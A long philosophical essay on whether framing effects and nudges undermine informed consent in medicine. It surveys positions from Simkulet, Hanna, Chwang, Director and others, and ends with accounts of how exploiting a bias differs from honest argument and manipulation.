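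Suppose a patient knows that 10 in 100 people die and how that compares with other hospitals, but is less afraid after hearing the word "survive". In *Nudging, informed consent and bullshit*, Simkulet argues that this patient may still have failed to understand, because any set of medical facts has an appropriate level of fear, anxiety or hope, and a patient who does not feel it has not fully grasped the facts. In Simkulet's example, a doctor describes rabies in such "cuddly language" that the patient is not worried about dying painfully without the vaccine. Simkulet also argues that if two descriptions predictably produce different reactions, this is evidence that people understand them differently.

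In Yeo's summary, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen replies that this sets too high a standard for understanding, because it requires patients to judge how worthwhile each option is. A doctor who chooses soothing words has still given accurate information about the risks and benefits.

Cohen seems right about most cases. The rabies patient probably is uninformed, but the simplest explanation is that he hasn't realised he will die without the vaccine. A doctor could check by asking him what will happen if he refuses it. If he answers correctly and shrugs, the doctor should worry about his state of mind rather than what he has been able to learn. There is no agreed amount of fear that a person should feel about a 10% risk of death. A mountaineer and a parent of small children could react very differently to the same odds and understand them equally well.

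One of Simkulet's own examples also supports this. Bert loves having surgery because he thinks it is brave, and he agrees to any operation he is offered. He passes a detailed written test about his cataract operation and then consents to it. Simkulet accepts that Bert's consent can be informed, because informed consent requires competence and understanding but not good reasons. Yet Bert's enthusiasm is hardly a fitting response to cataract surgery. An odd emotional reaction is better treated as a reason for a doctor to check what the patient has understood.

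A patient who can recite a risk but does not take it seriously would fail to meet Jansen's proposed condition of appreciation. But appreciation is a separate condition, so the patient could still have all the information.

### Whether nudging is bullshit

Simkulet's other argument is about what the doctor is doing, and it relies on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. In Simkulet's version, truth-tellers and liars both want the audience to believe what they say, while a bullshitter only wants the words to have some further effect. For example, a student named Emily, who has not read *Of Mice and Men*, gives a class report on how the strong mistreat the weak. She doesn't care whether the teacher believes it as long as she gets a good grade. Simkulet thinks a doctor who nudges is like Emily, because the doctor talks about risks in order to get a signature. If adequate disclosure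 requires telling the truth, and bullshitting is not telling the truth, then the doctor has not made an adequate disclosure and the consent is not informed.

One reply is that a doctor can inform and nudge at once. Simkulet answers critics in *At odds with the truth* and quotes their example of a doctor who correctly explains why a vaccine is important and adds that most people the patient's age get it. Simkulet doubts that one act can serve both purposes, and compares the attempt to explaining an operation while juggling chainsaws. The comparison seems unfair, because a single true sentence can inform and persuade without dividing the doctor's attention.

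Gelfand gives a more detailed reply in *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge*. Frankfurt's account defines bullshitters by their indifference to the truth and their misrepresentation of what they are up to. A doctor who describes the best treatment first may want the patient to believe every word, because that belief will lead the patient to choose the treatment. Patients should also expect doctors to guide them towards the option they think best. Gelfand's reply also applies to the surgeon with the survival figure, who needs the patient to believe that 90% survive, since the figure would persuade nobody who thought it was false.

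Simkulet's objection is stronger against a tactic that Cohen defends. A doctor gives a long but reasonable amount of detail, expecting the patient to tire of listening and accept a good option before hearing about the others. Cohen holds that the patient has decided to forgo further information. But if the patient never learns that a serious alternative exists, it is hard to call the choice between treatments informed, whether or not the doctor is bullshitting.

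Gelfand also denies that untruthfulness always spoils consent. In one example, Dr Manuel tells a distracted cancer patient that chemotherapy will probably give him only three months and a great deal of pain. Once she has his attention, she admits that she exaggerated and tells him to expect six to eight months, with periods when he feels normal. He then chooses chemotherapy with the correct facts in mind. The lie may be wrong, but it does not leave him uninformed. A doctor who reads out an excellent leaflet without thinking about what it says could also leave a patient very well informed. Simkulet's charge is therefore mainly a criticism of the doctor's conduct, and it does not show that the patient lacks any particular fact.

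### Whether people must know how they are being influenced

The surgical patient may know everything relevant about the operation except why the surgeon chose the word "survive". Simkulet thinks this matters because patients who do not realise that the doctor may be nudging them do not understand what is going on, while those who do realise it must also work out why the doctor chose each phrase.

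Director replies that consent does not require doctors to reveal their use of framing, just as a furniture seller need not explain a sales pitch. Telling patients about framing does not stop it from working, so Director considers that information no more relevant to their decision than the operating theatre's room number.

Some evidence supports the factual part of this reply. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviews experiments in which researchers told people about a nudge, usually a default, before they chose. The message rarely made the nudge less effective. In one exception, the share of people who donated part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50%. A few messages made people more likely to go along with the nudge.

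However, Michaelsen also found that many participants had not understood the message. In several studies, about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. Other people may have noticed the nudge without being told, as 71% of students did with a default in one study. So these experiments do not show that people who learn how a nudge works will ignore the information.

Director's conclusion would not follow even if they did. A patient who has firmly decided on an operation may not change her mind when she hears the risks, but the surgeon still has to tell her. A fact can therefore be relevant even if it would not change the decision. On Bromwich and Millum's account, relevance also depends on what the patient would reasonably expect to hear, and many patients would probably want to know that their surgeon had picked a number to persuade them. Michaelsen reports that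 in some studies people thought worse of those responsible for a nudge when they later found out about it.

Gelfand suggests that doctors use a "meta-nudge", his term for telling patients how a nudge may affect them. A surgeon might say that hearing success rates tends to make people more willing to have surgery, or that a surgeon's wearing scrubs to the consultation can have the same effect. Gelfand bases his hopes on an experiment in which a priming cue shifted people's attitude to risk, and drawing their attention to the cue reversed its effect. He knows of no such test of nudges in medicine, and the studies of defaults that Michaelsen reviews give less reason for optimism. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that people may be able to resist a nudge even when it is not transparent, so secrecy alone does not show that a patient was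 unable to refuse.

Giving a patient both the survival and mortality figures is simpler than explaining framing effects to her, and it tells her something about the operation itself. A patient who does not know why the surgeon chose one figure lacks knowledge about how she came to decide, but she may still know everything that matters about what she has agreed to. If the surgeon's silence about that choice invalidates her consent, the reason is more likely to be that it gave the surgeon too much control than that it left her uninformed.

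### The therapeutic misconception

Some research volunteers receive a full explanation of a trial and still hold a false belief about it, for example that a doctor will choose their drug when it will be assigned at random. Appelbaum and his colleagues named this the therapeutic misconception in 1982.

Unlike the surgical patient, who can correctly say how many people die in the operation, a volunteer with the misconception gives the wrong answer when asked who decides which drug she will get. She is misinformed about what she has joined, although the researcher withheld nothing. Miller and Wertheimer argue that consent like hers can be valid in low-risk trials despite her misunderstanding.

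The misconception may arise much as the inferences that Sher and McKenzie studied do. Doctors usually suggest something to a patient because they think it will help that patient. McKenzie and colleagues note that people can take even a default as an implicit recommendation, so an invitation from one's own doctor to join a trial could easily seem like a recommendation too. That inference would serve patients well in ordinary care, but it misleads them in a randomised trial. This is only a possible explanation, and wishful thinking may be just as important.

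Unrealistic optimism is a harder case. A volunteer may know that a drug helps one person in fifty and still expect, for no particular reason, to be that one. She is right about the trial but wrong about her own chances, and because her decision is about those chances, she is misinformed on a point that matters. Another volunteer might say "I think it will work for me" to keep her spirits up, while accepting that it probably won't. She is not mistaken, but a researcher who reads only her questionnaire answer could confuse her with the first volunteer.

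### Which biases leave a person misinformed

Knowing which bias swayed a person is not enough to tell whether they are misinformed. A patient who overestimates the risk of a rare complication because a neighbour died of it is wrong about the odds, however well the doctor explained them. The readers in Milan who added up cumulative deaths were also wrong about the lung cancer figures. A patient who takes "90% survive" to mean at least 90%, or who wrongly infers that 90% is better than usual, is misinformed too. In each case, the person has a false belief that a doctor could identify and correct, perhaps by asking them to explain the risk in their own words.

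Whether a person who accepts a default is informed depends on why she leaves it in place. A patient who does not notice a pre-ticked box may not know she is making a choice, and then she fails even Millum and Bromwich's short test of understanding. If she takes the tick as medical advice when it is only an administrator's habit, she is misinformed about why the box is ticked. If she knows she can untick it and doesn't bother, she is informed.

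Other biases change only how much weight people give to what they know. A surgical patient is informed if they can state both figures and know how they compare with those for other treatments, even if the word "survive" still sways them. Any objection to the decision would be that the patient judged badly.

People disagree about whether it is good for a patient to be influenced by a doctor's wording. McKenzie and colleagues asked people to imagine a patient hearing either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick, and showed them a pie chart to make clear that the results were the same. Just over half thought being influenced by the wording would be in the patient's interest. Arguments for and against that view made no significant difference to their answers.

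McKenzie and colleagues also note that people's values are often imprecise. Someone might value a hat at between $10 and $20 without an exact price in mind. A patient may care about surviving the operation and about being alive in five years without having decided how much of one to give up for the other. If those values favour neither treatment, the patient can choose surgery under one description and radiation under another without making a mistake either time.

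## Whether consent counts if another wording would have reversed it

Suppose the surgical patient understands the operation, and the surgeon quoted the survival figure out of habit, not to influence her. It is still unclear whether her agreement gives the surgeon permission, because she would have refused if the surgeon had quoted the mortality figure instead.

### Hanna's argument

People consent to an act under a certain description, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Hanna (2011), in *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects*, asks what happens when a person would accept an act under one description and refuse it under another that is just as informative. For the surgical patient, the argument runs roughly as follows:

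1. A patient waives her right against an operation if she consents to it under a morally relevant description, and keeps the right if she is disposed to refuse it under such a description.
2. "90% survive" and "10% die" are both morally relevant descriptions, and they are equally informative.
3. The patient consents under the first description and is disposed to refuse under the second.
4. So there are strong grounds for saying that she has waived her right, and strong grounds for saying that she has kept it.
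5. The surgeon's choice between the descriptions cannot settle the matter, because it is too trivial to determine whether an operation is permissible.
6. So her consent cannot settle whether the surgeon may operate.

The argument gives weight to a refusal that the patient never made, but possible refusals often matter. The patients in Brooklyn who agreed to a "skin test" would presumably have refused an injection of live cancer cells, which helps show what was wrong with their consent. Hanna accepts that consent is insufficiently informed if the person is disposed to refuse under a more informative description, a principle that covers such cases. The argument about framing extends this principle to descriptions that are equally informative. Some would reply that a patient only needs enough information. Hanna answers that this reply considers the quantity of information and ignores everything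 else that affects a choice.

Hanna also draws a broader and more tentative conclusion. Framing effects are common, so if they make consent invalid, we may have to reconsider whether consent waives rights at all. Consent might be useful mainly as evidence of what is good for a person. Director reads Hanna as wanting doctors to frame treatments so that patients choose the medically better one. Hanna's later book, *In Our Best Interest* (2018), defends paternalism, which is interference with people's choices, without their endorsement, to protect them from harm.

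### Whether a possible refusal matters

Gelinas replies that a tendency to reverse one's choice between equivalent frames does not by itself invalidate consent. Whether this is right depends on why it matters that someone might have refused. Ronald Dworkin and Judith Jarvis Thomson held that what people would have agreed to matters only because it helps to reveal something else that has moral force. The Brooklyn patients' possible refusal matters, on this view, because it reveals that a physician hid an important fact from them. The surgical patient's possible refusal reveals no hidden fact, because the other description is no more informative than the one she heard. This does not refute Hanna outright, because other philosophers, including Stark and Kuflik, think that hypothetical consent sometimes has moral weight of its own.

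Gelinas also casts doubt on premise 2. A person may be insufficiently informed because a doctor described the act badly, or because she failed to understand a good description. If doctors know that mortality figures regularly cause small misunderstandings, then "10% die" may not be an adequate description on its own. The refusal a patient would have given after hearing only that figure would then be a sign of confusion, and her actual consent would be the better guide.

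A little evidence supports this. Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?*, reviewed research on describing the side effects of treatments and found one study that measured how likely people thought the side effects were. People overestimated the risk under both the positive and the negative description, but by less under the positive one. A single study of side effects is weak evidence about surgical deaths, though, and a survival figure could lead some patients to underestimate the risk. Hanna's problem also remains for any patient who understands the odds equally well under both descriptions.

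Shlomo Cohen would give priority to what the patient actually said. Cohen's *Nudging and Informed Consent* (2013) defends nudging patients in a wide range of cases, while conceding that nudging can improperly exploit their weaknesses. One of its arguments, that hypothetical consent is not real consent, also applies when nobody nudges. The surgical patient actually prefers the operation, even if the wording produced that preference, and her preference against it is only one she would have had under different wording.

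Chwang (2015), in *Consent's Been Framed*, replies that this argument would also validate consent given in ignorance of the risks. A patient who agrees to an operation without hearing the risks also has an actual preference for it, and the refusal she would have given had she known them is just as hypothetical as a refusal under another wording. Yet few people would call her consent valid. Chwang wants consent that is both actual and free of defects. His reply shows that Cohen needs a further argument, but it does not show that consent is defective when another wording would have reversed it, as it is when the patient doesn't know the risks.

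Blumenthal-Barby (2013), in *On Nudging and Informed Consent*, argues that a preference is not really the patient's own if someone else induced it. One of her comparisons is to a meddling neurosurgeon who implants preferences in a person's brain. Some philosophers, such as Harry Frankfurt, think that person could still act autonomously, but only if she identifies with the implanted preference. The comparison fits a surgeon who is trying to steer the patient much better than one who speaks from habit. It also applies whichever answer the patient gives. If the word "survive" gave the patient a preference that is not her own, the word "die" would have done the same, and she has no preference of her own for the surgeon to respect.

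Frankfurt's condition may be more useful here, because a surgeon can ask a patient whether she stands by her decision. Some of the seriously ill patients in Halpern's trial kept their answers after learning about the defaults, and they may have identified with those answers in this way.

### Whether a trivial cause spoils consent

Director attacks the argument at premise 5. In Director's example, a furniture seller truthfully tells a customer that 90% of sofas of a certain model last more than five years. The seller knows that this customer would be less likely to buy if told that 10% do not. The customer buys the sofa, and Director thinks the sale is plainly valid. If the sale is valid when the seller picked the figure to persuade, it should also be valid when the seller picked it by accident.

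Director thinks Hanna relies on the principle that consent is invalid if it depends on an arbitrary influence, meaning one that adds no information. Ordinary life has many counterexamples. People agree to sex partly because of how someone smells, and to plans with friends because they happen to be in a good mood. It would also be absurd for a waiter to refuse to bring a customer the salad special she chose because she would have chosen the steak special if he had mentioned it.

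These examples make premise 5 look doubtful. The permissibility of surgery depends on the choice of words only because the words affected the patient's decision, which makes the dependence less strange than it first seems. A promise is just as binding if the person would not have made it in different weather. Hanna could answer that people consent to acts under descriptions, whereas the weather is not a way of describing what someone promised. However, the surgical patient knows that a 90% survival rate means a 10% death rate, so it is hard to say that she consented to the operation under one description and not the other.

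Director also considers the narrower principle that consent is invalid if it depends on an influence that *ought not* to be relevant to the decision. Director finds this more plausible but rejects it as paternalistic, arguing that competent adults have a right to make inconsistent and irrational choices without interference. Director sees disagreement over this principle as simply a dispute between paternalists and their opponents.

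That seems too quick, because if the patient's consent is invalid, she still has her right, and the surgeon must leave her alone. The argument doesn't justify treating her against her will unless we also accept Hanna's doubts about whether consent matters. Turning away a competent adult who has asked for an operation is still somewhat paternalistic, but it interferes much less than operating on someone who has refused.

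The sofa and salad examples also show less about surgery than they seem to. The sofa sale would probably be valid even if the seller had said nothing about how long the sofas last. The waiter never mentioned the steak, but a surgeon who never mentioned radiation therapy could hardly rely on the patient's choice of surgery. Consent to an ordinary purchase can be valid despite a good deal of ignorance, so it is unsurprising that it can be valid despite framing too. Hanna's argument is limited to cases where "informed consent is generally thought necessary to waive rights", which may well exclude sofa sales.

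### The parallel with ignorance

Chwang bases a middle position on this connection between ignorance and framing. A person can validly agree to buy a bicycle even if the seller never mentioned the risk of serious injury and she would not have bought it had she known. But if a surgeon doesn't mention the risk of serious injury from an operation, the patient's consent may be invalid. Chwang thinks framing follows the same pattern. A bicycle seller may tell a customer that 90% of riders are satisfied, even if she would have walked out on hearing that 10% are dissatisfied. To decide whether framing can invalidate consent to surgery, we therefore need to ask why patients must be informed when cyclists need not be, and whether the same reasons apply to framing.

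Chwang tentatively offers two reasons. One is that medical decisions usually have higher stakes. Deciding whether to treat prostate cancer matters much more than deciding whether to buy a bicycle, so it is more important that the patient choose autonomously. People choose more autonomously when they know the relevant facts and, Chwang argues, when they can reason consistently. A patient whose answer changes with the wording is not reasoning consistently.

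Someone might object that the patient is consistent, because the word "survival" changes what she values and makes her more willing to take risks. Chwang replies that it is irrational to change one's values because of a word one has just heard. But the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, denies that giving the same answer to logically equivalent descriptions is a general requirement of rationality. A patient with imprecise values may also have no settled values for her answer to contradict. Chwang's first reason therefore applies most clearly to a patient whose answer departs from her settled values.

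The second reason is the gap in knowledge between doctors and patients. Medical information is complex and changes quickly, so it is unreasonable to expect patients to find and assess it for themselves. Doctors have to know it anyway, and explaining it helps patients far more than it burdens doctors. Chwang argues that this reason extends to framing, even though doctors are not psychologists and are susceptible to framing themselves, because a doctor's duties depend on what the profession *should* know. Somebody on the team should be an expert on framing, but it need not be the surgeon, just as the technician who runs an MRI scanner need not be able to explain its risks.

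Director doubts that medicine is special in either respect. Buying a house is a high-stakes decision, and estate agents and lenders probably frame what they say to buyers, yet nobody thinks the sales are invalid. Car sellers and loan officers know far more than their customers. Doctors have a special duty to inform, but Director thinks a surgeon who gives the survival figure has withheld nothing. Doctors also have a duty to benefit their patients, and a surgeon who uses a frame to lead a patient into a bad operation breaks it. Director thinks this is wrong but doesn't affect whether the patient consented.

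The comparison with house buyers is not entirely convincing. A house buyer can hire a surveyor and a lawyer to check what the seller says, but a patient usually relies on the surgeon both to describe the operation and to advise on it. Director mostly considers the differences between medicine and commerce one at a time, but they may matter more together.

Director's reply does expose a gap in the parallel between framing and ignorance. High stakes and unequal knowledge are reasons to care about anything that damages a patient's autonomy as ignorance does, but they do not show that framing damages it in that way. A patient who has never heard about a risk cannot take it into account, however hard she thinks, whereas the surgical patient can do so just by noticing that 10% die.

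Chwang and Cohen also disagree about which defects can make consent invalid. Cohen cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who holds that informed consent exists to prevent coercion and deception. Giving someone a true survival figure involves neither. Chwang answers that a drunk person's consent to sex can be invalid even if nobody coerced or deceived them. The example shows that coercion and deception are not the only defects that can invalidate consent, but drunkenness, like the sedative in Dougherty's example, impairs judgment in general, and framing does not.

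### Three remedies that Chwang rejects

If framing can invalidate consent, the surgeon needs a remedy. One idea is to appeal to hypothetical consent and operate if the patient would have agreed had she not been susceptible to framing. In practice, the surgeon has no good way to find this out. Chwang's more basic objection is that a surgeon who has not told a patient about the risks cannot make up for it by saying that she would have agreed anyway, and the same should apply to framing.

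Chwang allows exceptions. An emergency operation on an unconscious patient may be permissible because she would have agreed to it. If there is time to ask a patient for consent but not to explain everything, it might be enough that she agrees and would still have agreed with all the information. Most surgical patients are not in either situation.

Faden and Beauchamp favoured giving the patient both the survival and death figures. Chwang objects that the patient may still be swayed by whichever figure comes first, in which case "90% survive and 10% die" and "10% die and 90% survive" are two new frames. The study that Yeo cites is evidence against this, but Chwang also objects that a patient who is cautious by temperament may become more optimistic than she would like whenever she hears the word "survival", wherever it comes in the sentence.

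The surgeon could also look for a neutral frame, such as a pie chart with 90% of its area marked for survival. Chwang cites evidence that pie charts can remove framing effects, but denies that this makes them neutral. A pie chart is a third way of presenting the same facts, and a patient whose eye goes to the red part might agree when red stands for survival and refuse when it stands for death. People's real wishes also differ. Two patients might both refuse after hearing the mortality figure and both agree after seeing the chart, although only one really wants the operation.

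### Consent that is stable across frames

Chwang concludes that no single frame reliably reveals what a patient wants, so the aim should be a decision that stays the same whichever frame the surgeon uses. The remedy for framing is to remove its effect, just as the remedy for ignorance is to inform the patient. If a magic hat could make patients perfectly consistent, the surgeon could have them wear it, explain the operation and then ask for consent.

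This proposal also refers to what a patient would have said, so it can look like the hypothetical consent that Chwang has just rejected. There are two different conditions here:

- The patient would consent if she were unbiased.
- The patient does consent, and would also have consented under every other frame.

The first condition is about an imagined version of the patient and can be true of someone whose real answer changes with the wording. The second is about the patient as she is. If it is true, she is not subject to a framing effect, which by definition would change her answer.

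Suppose Ana agrees to the operation whether she is given the survival figure or the mortality figure. Ben agrees when given the survival figure and refuses when given the mortality figure, but after careful reflection he would agree under both. Clara gives the same answers as Ben, but after careful reflection she would refuse under both. Ana and Ben meet the first condition and Clara does not, but the surgeon cannot tell Ben from Clara by their present answers. Only Ana meets the second condition. Ben has to do the reflecting to meet it, and his consent is then real and no longer depends on a guess about what he would decide.

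Chwang suggests that doctors begin by explaining the framing effect. Gelfand's meta-nudge is similar, but it is meant to return patients to the state they were in before the nudge. That makes sense for someone who already had a view about surgery, but a patient who had no view until she heard a figure has no earlier view to return to. A warning may also make people overcorrect, as it did in the priming experiment Gelfand cites, and a patient could then refuse an operation just because she now distrusts good news.

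The evidence on whether explanations work is not encouraging. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2017) told people about the defaults in a hypothetical advance directive, either before or after they filled it in, and then let them revise their answers. The defaults still affected what they chose. Chwang is not committed to explanations, though. Chwang also mentions a study in which telling people to "think like a scientist" reduced framing effects, and the questionnaires about pros and cons, which have had mixed results.

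Checking that a patient's decision has become stable is also difficult, since she may repeat an answer only to seem consistent. Chwang complains that nobody can tell what a patient would choose if she were unbiased, and to some extent nobody can tell what she would have said under another frame either. The difference is that researchers can test whether a method removes framing effects in groups of patients. A surgeon who uses a method that has passed such a test has some reason to trust the result.

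As a short cut, a surgeon could give only the less favourable figure, since anyone who agrees after hearing that 10% die would very probably have agreed after hearing that 90% survive. But this would put off some patients who have good reason to want the operation, and it works badly when there is more than one treatment. In the lung cancer study, the wording least favourable to surgery was the most favourable to radiation.

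### Whether stability asks too much

Nobody can remove every bias from a decision. Brooks (2013), in *Should we nudge informed consent?*, concludes that doctors should stop asking whether to nudge and ask how best to do it. Chwang replies by again comparing bias to ignorance. Nobody can remove all of a patient's ignorance either, and patients do not have to study chemistry before they choose between two drugs. Just as doctors must disclose the most important facts, they must deal with the most important framing effects. They do not have to deal with effects too subtle for anyone to notice, since they do not have to disclose facts that nobody could expect them to know.

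This is a sensible reply, but it changes the proposal a good deal. Suppose a surgeon addresses the effect of presenting survival rather than mortality figures, but the patient's choice is so close that different colours in a pie chart would still have reversed it. Her consent is valid on the relaxed standard. So, as Gelinas maintains, the fact that another frame would have reversed a choice is not enough to invalidate consent. Chwang's view then becomes a claim that surgeons have a duty to address serious and well-known framing effects. Bromwich and Millum's account of disclosure has a similar implication, since it holds that investigators should attend to well-known biases.

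Chwang also considers a patient who keeps reversing her choice after a thorough explanation. Whether her consent counts depends on the purpose of consent. If consent exists to secure fully rational and autonomous decisions, a patient who cannot understand framing effects is incompetent, and her consent has no force. If it exists to give people a reasonable chance to refuse, a sincere attempt to explain the effect may be enough. Chwang does not choose between these views. The first has the strange and unwelcome result that the radiologists in the lung cancer study, who were as susceptible to framing as the patients, would be incompetent to consent to their own treatment.

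Another objection is that different ways of removing a bias could lead to different decisions. In Chwang's example, a patient told to think like a scientist might agree however the choice is worded, but if told to think like an insurance agent she might always refuse, perhaps because insurance makes her think about what could go wrong. Both decisions would be stable across wordings, so stability cannot show which one she really wants.

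Chwang answers that there is no evidence that this happens, and that if it did, doctors could explain this second bias as well. The second part of the answer is not very satisfying, because the explanation would also have to take some form, and another form might have led to another stable decision. Chwang rejected the pie chart because it might not bring out a patient's genuine wishes, and the same objection applies to the method of debiasing.

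The objection is less worrying if consent does not have to reveal a preference the patient already had. People often form their preferences while deciding. If the patient has thought about the operation as a scientist might and is content with her answer, it is hard to see why her consent should fail because she could have thought about it in another sensible way. But this defence of Chwang also helps Director, who would say the same about a patient who thought about the chance of survival and could have thought about the chance of death.

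### Five verdicts on the surgical patient

The five philosophers would judge the surgical patient's consent differently, even though her surgeon had no wish to influence her:

| | Does her consent give permission? | What would change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna | It cannot settle the matter | Agreement under both descriptions |
| Gelinas | Yes, if nothing else is wrong with it | Evidence that she did not understand |
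| Cohen | Yes, because it is her actual preference | Coercion or deception |
| Director | Yes | Coercion, deception or incompetence |
| Chwang | No, unless the surgeon deals with the framing effect | A stable decision, or perhaps a sincere attempt to help her reach one |

Hanna and Chwang both want the patient to agree under every relevant description, but Hanna doubts that people who are susceptible to framing can give valid consent, whereas Chwang thinks that doctors can remove the effect. This disagreement is partly about facts, and better debiasing methods could resolve it. They would not resolve Chwang's dispute with Director, who says that respect for consent would not require doctors to debias patients even if they could.

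Gelfand would settle part of this dispute by asking patients what they want. Some want their doctor to guide them towards the best treatment, while others care much more about deciding for themselves. A surgeon could find out early which kind each patient is, and take more care over framing with those who value their independence. This works best when there is time to talk, and a patient's answer could depend on how the surgeon words the question.

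The five views also differ about refusals. Director would say that the surgeon must respect a refusal, even one that depended on the wording. Hanna rejects the idea that the patient's actual choice governs the case, whether she consents or refuses. Taken strictly, this argument would allow the surgeon to set aside a competent patient's refusal and consider what is good for her. Most people will find that harder to accept than the claim that her consent was defective. One way to avoid this result is to treat consent and refusal differently. The patient has a right against the operation until she waives it, so if it is unclear whether she has waived it, the surgeon should not operate.

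That rule is safe when the alternative is to leave a healthy person alone, but it causes trouble for a lung cancer patient whose choice between surgery and radiation depends on the wording. She would turn down each treatment under one of the descriptions, so a surgeon who insisted on stable consent could give her neither. Yet she wants treatment whichever description she hears. Once the surgeon has made an honest effort to show her both sets of figures and help her think them through, it seems better to accept her choice than to leave her cancer untreated because she might have chosen differently.

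## How exploiting a bias differs from honest argument

A surgeon who quotes the survival rate instead of the death rate to get a signature is using the patient's bias, and many people would call that manipulation. Yet doctors, salespeople and friends try to change people's minds all the time, and much of this is harmless. Exploiting a bias is easier to distinguish from honest argument when the speaker can do more than choose between two numbers.

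Suppose Nora, who is sixty, has her retirement savings in shares, and the market has just fallen by a quarter. She is frightened and wants to be told that her money is safe. Her adviser, Paul, earns a commission if she moves her savings into a ten-year bond that pays 1% a year and guarantees to return everything she puts in. The guarantee does not cover inflation, so if prices rise by 3% a year, her savings will buy about 18% less in ten years than they do now.

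Nora cares about spending power, and her bias is to treat a guaranteed sum of money as if it guaranteed spending power. Wanting safety is not itself a bias. The promise of certainty in Tversky and Kahneman's vaccine study had an appeal similar to that of the guaranteed sum.

### Four things to do with a bias

Paul could correct the bias by showing Nora what her savings are likely to buy in ten years under each option, so that she stops assuming that "guaranteed" means "safe". This is honest argument because he gives her reasons he believes are good and relevant.

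He could also work around the bias. Nora may stay frightened whatever he tells her, so he might suggest that she decide in a month, or give her a comparison that doesn't use the word "guaranteed". She would still have the bias, but it would be less likely to affect her decision.

Paul would satisfy the bias by giving Nora the certainty she craves, perhaps saying "You'll be fine" just because she is upset. He exploits the bias if he uses it to lead her to a decision he has already chosen, for example by repeating "guaranteed" until she feels relieved enough to sign.

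Whether someone is satisfying a bias or exploiting it depends on what they want. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill imagines Dick Cheney flattering George W. Bush as a man with the courage to make tough decisions, so that Bush will approve the invasion of Iraq. If Cheney had only wanted Bush to like him, he would have been satisfying Bush's vanity, not exploiting it. The flattery still wouldn't have been harmless. An adviser who tells every client "You'll be fine" because it keeps them coming back may leave them as badly misinformed as one who is trying to sell them a bond.

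Selling Nora the bond doesn't necessarily exploit her either. If she understands the effect of inflation and still wants the guarantee because it lets her sleep, she is paying for something she values. But if an adviser tells her to wait because he expects her to be overconfident once the market recovers, he is waiting for a bias that suits him better rather than working around her fear.

### Hidden influence and pressure

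*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator exploits someone's weaknesses in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's power to decide, while coercion takes away the acceptable alternatives. On this view, manipulation doesn't have to create a false belief. The definition fits Paul's sales talk well, because Nora doesn't notice that one word has relieved her more than any of the figures.

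The view that manipulation is hidden doesn't fit cases in which the victim can see it happening. In another of Barnhill's examples, Mike thinks his daughter Janice should save her money instead of going to Brazil, but he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice may see what he is doing and still cancel the trip out of guilt. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) discusses the reply that manipulators hide their intentions even when their methods are obvious. But a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the intention nor the method.

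A person can exploit a bias openly. The experiments that Michaelsen reviewed suggest that nudges usually keep working after people have been told about them. Suppose Paul admits that he says "guaranteed" because it gets people to sign, and Nora signs anyway because the word is such a relief. Paul is still exploiting her bias, even though he no longer hides his influence.

Faden and Beauchamp, writing with Nancy King, described a kind of manipulation that works by pressure. In their example, a physician makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the intimidated patient agrees to take it. The patient could refuse, so this isn't coercion, but nobody has convinced the patient that the drug is a good idea. Pressure explains nagging and guilt trips, and it would explain Paul's conduct if he rang Nora every evening until she gave in. It doesn't explain how Shakespeare's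 Iago ruins Othello by feeding him false suspicions while posing as his friend, or Paul's use of the word "guaranteed", which makes it no harder for Nora to say no. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, most writers who explain manipulation as pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way.

Joel Rudinow defined manipulation in 1978 as influence that uses deception or plays on a supposed weakness. This definition fits the exploitation of biases well, but it doesn't explain what deception and playing on a weakness have in common.

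### Faulty states of mind

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is a kind of trickery. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that the manipulator thinks should govern them. Ideally, beliefs are true, attention goes to what matters most, and emotions fit the situation. On this account, Paul manipulates Nora if he thinks she is focusing too much on the guarantee and encourages her to focus on it more.

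This explains why the same tactic can be manipulative in one setting and not in another. Barnhill contrasts Janice's cancelled trip with a case in which Janice has embezzled money and Mike tells her repeatedly that it was wrong, until she feels guilty and returns it. Mike makes her feel guilty in both cases, but she has something to feel guilty about only in the second. Similarly, baking biscuits before showing buyers round a house is manipulative, because a pleasant smell on the day of the visit is a poor reason to buy a house. Putting biscuits in a bakery window is not manipulative, because their smell is a good reason to buy one.

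An adviser might share Nora's mistake and sincerely think the guarantee makes her savings safe. Noggle's account uses the manipulator's own ideals as the standard, so on that account this adviser is incompetent but doesn't manipulate her. Hanna would instead apply an objective standard, which might count the adviser as a manipulator too.

Barnhill thinks Noggle's definition is too broad. She imagines Karl Rove telling Bush, truthfully as far as Rove knows, that invading Iraq will get him re-elected. If Bush invades for that reason, he is far too self-interested by anyone's ideals, including Rove's, but Barnhill sees Rove's remark as advice, not manipulation. She therefore counts an influence as manipulation only if it makes people fall short of ideals in ways that are typically bad for them or likely to be bad in the circumstances. She also has to add exceptions for lying and intimidation,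 which she admits may look ad hoc.

Well-meaning nudges are harder for the trickery account to explain. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a school cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that pupils eat more healthily. Klenk considers this manipulative, but the manager is not trying to give anyone a faulty state of mind. If pupils choose their lunch for a silly reason, that is only a side effect of his getting them to eat well.

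Noggle's more recent theory, set out in a 2025 book and summarised in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026), may answer this objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it treats manipulation as influence that *operates by* inducing a mistake. The cafeteria manager can therefore manipulate the pupils without wanting them to make a mistake, as long as his method depends on one. The theory also counts both trickery and pressure as ways of inducing mistakes. Trickery leads people into a faulty state of mind, and pressure leads them to act against their own better judgment. On this view, if Nora still thinks she should wait but signs to stop the phone calls, Paul has manipulated her.

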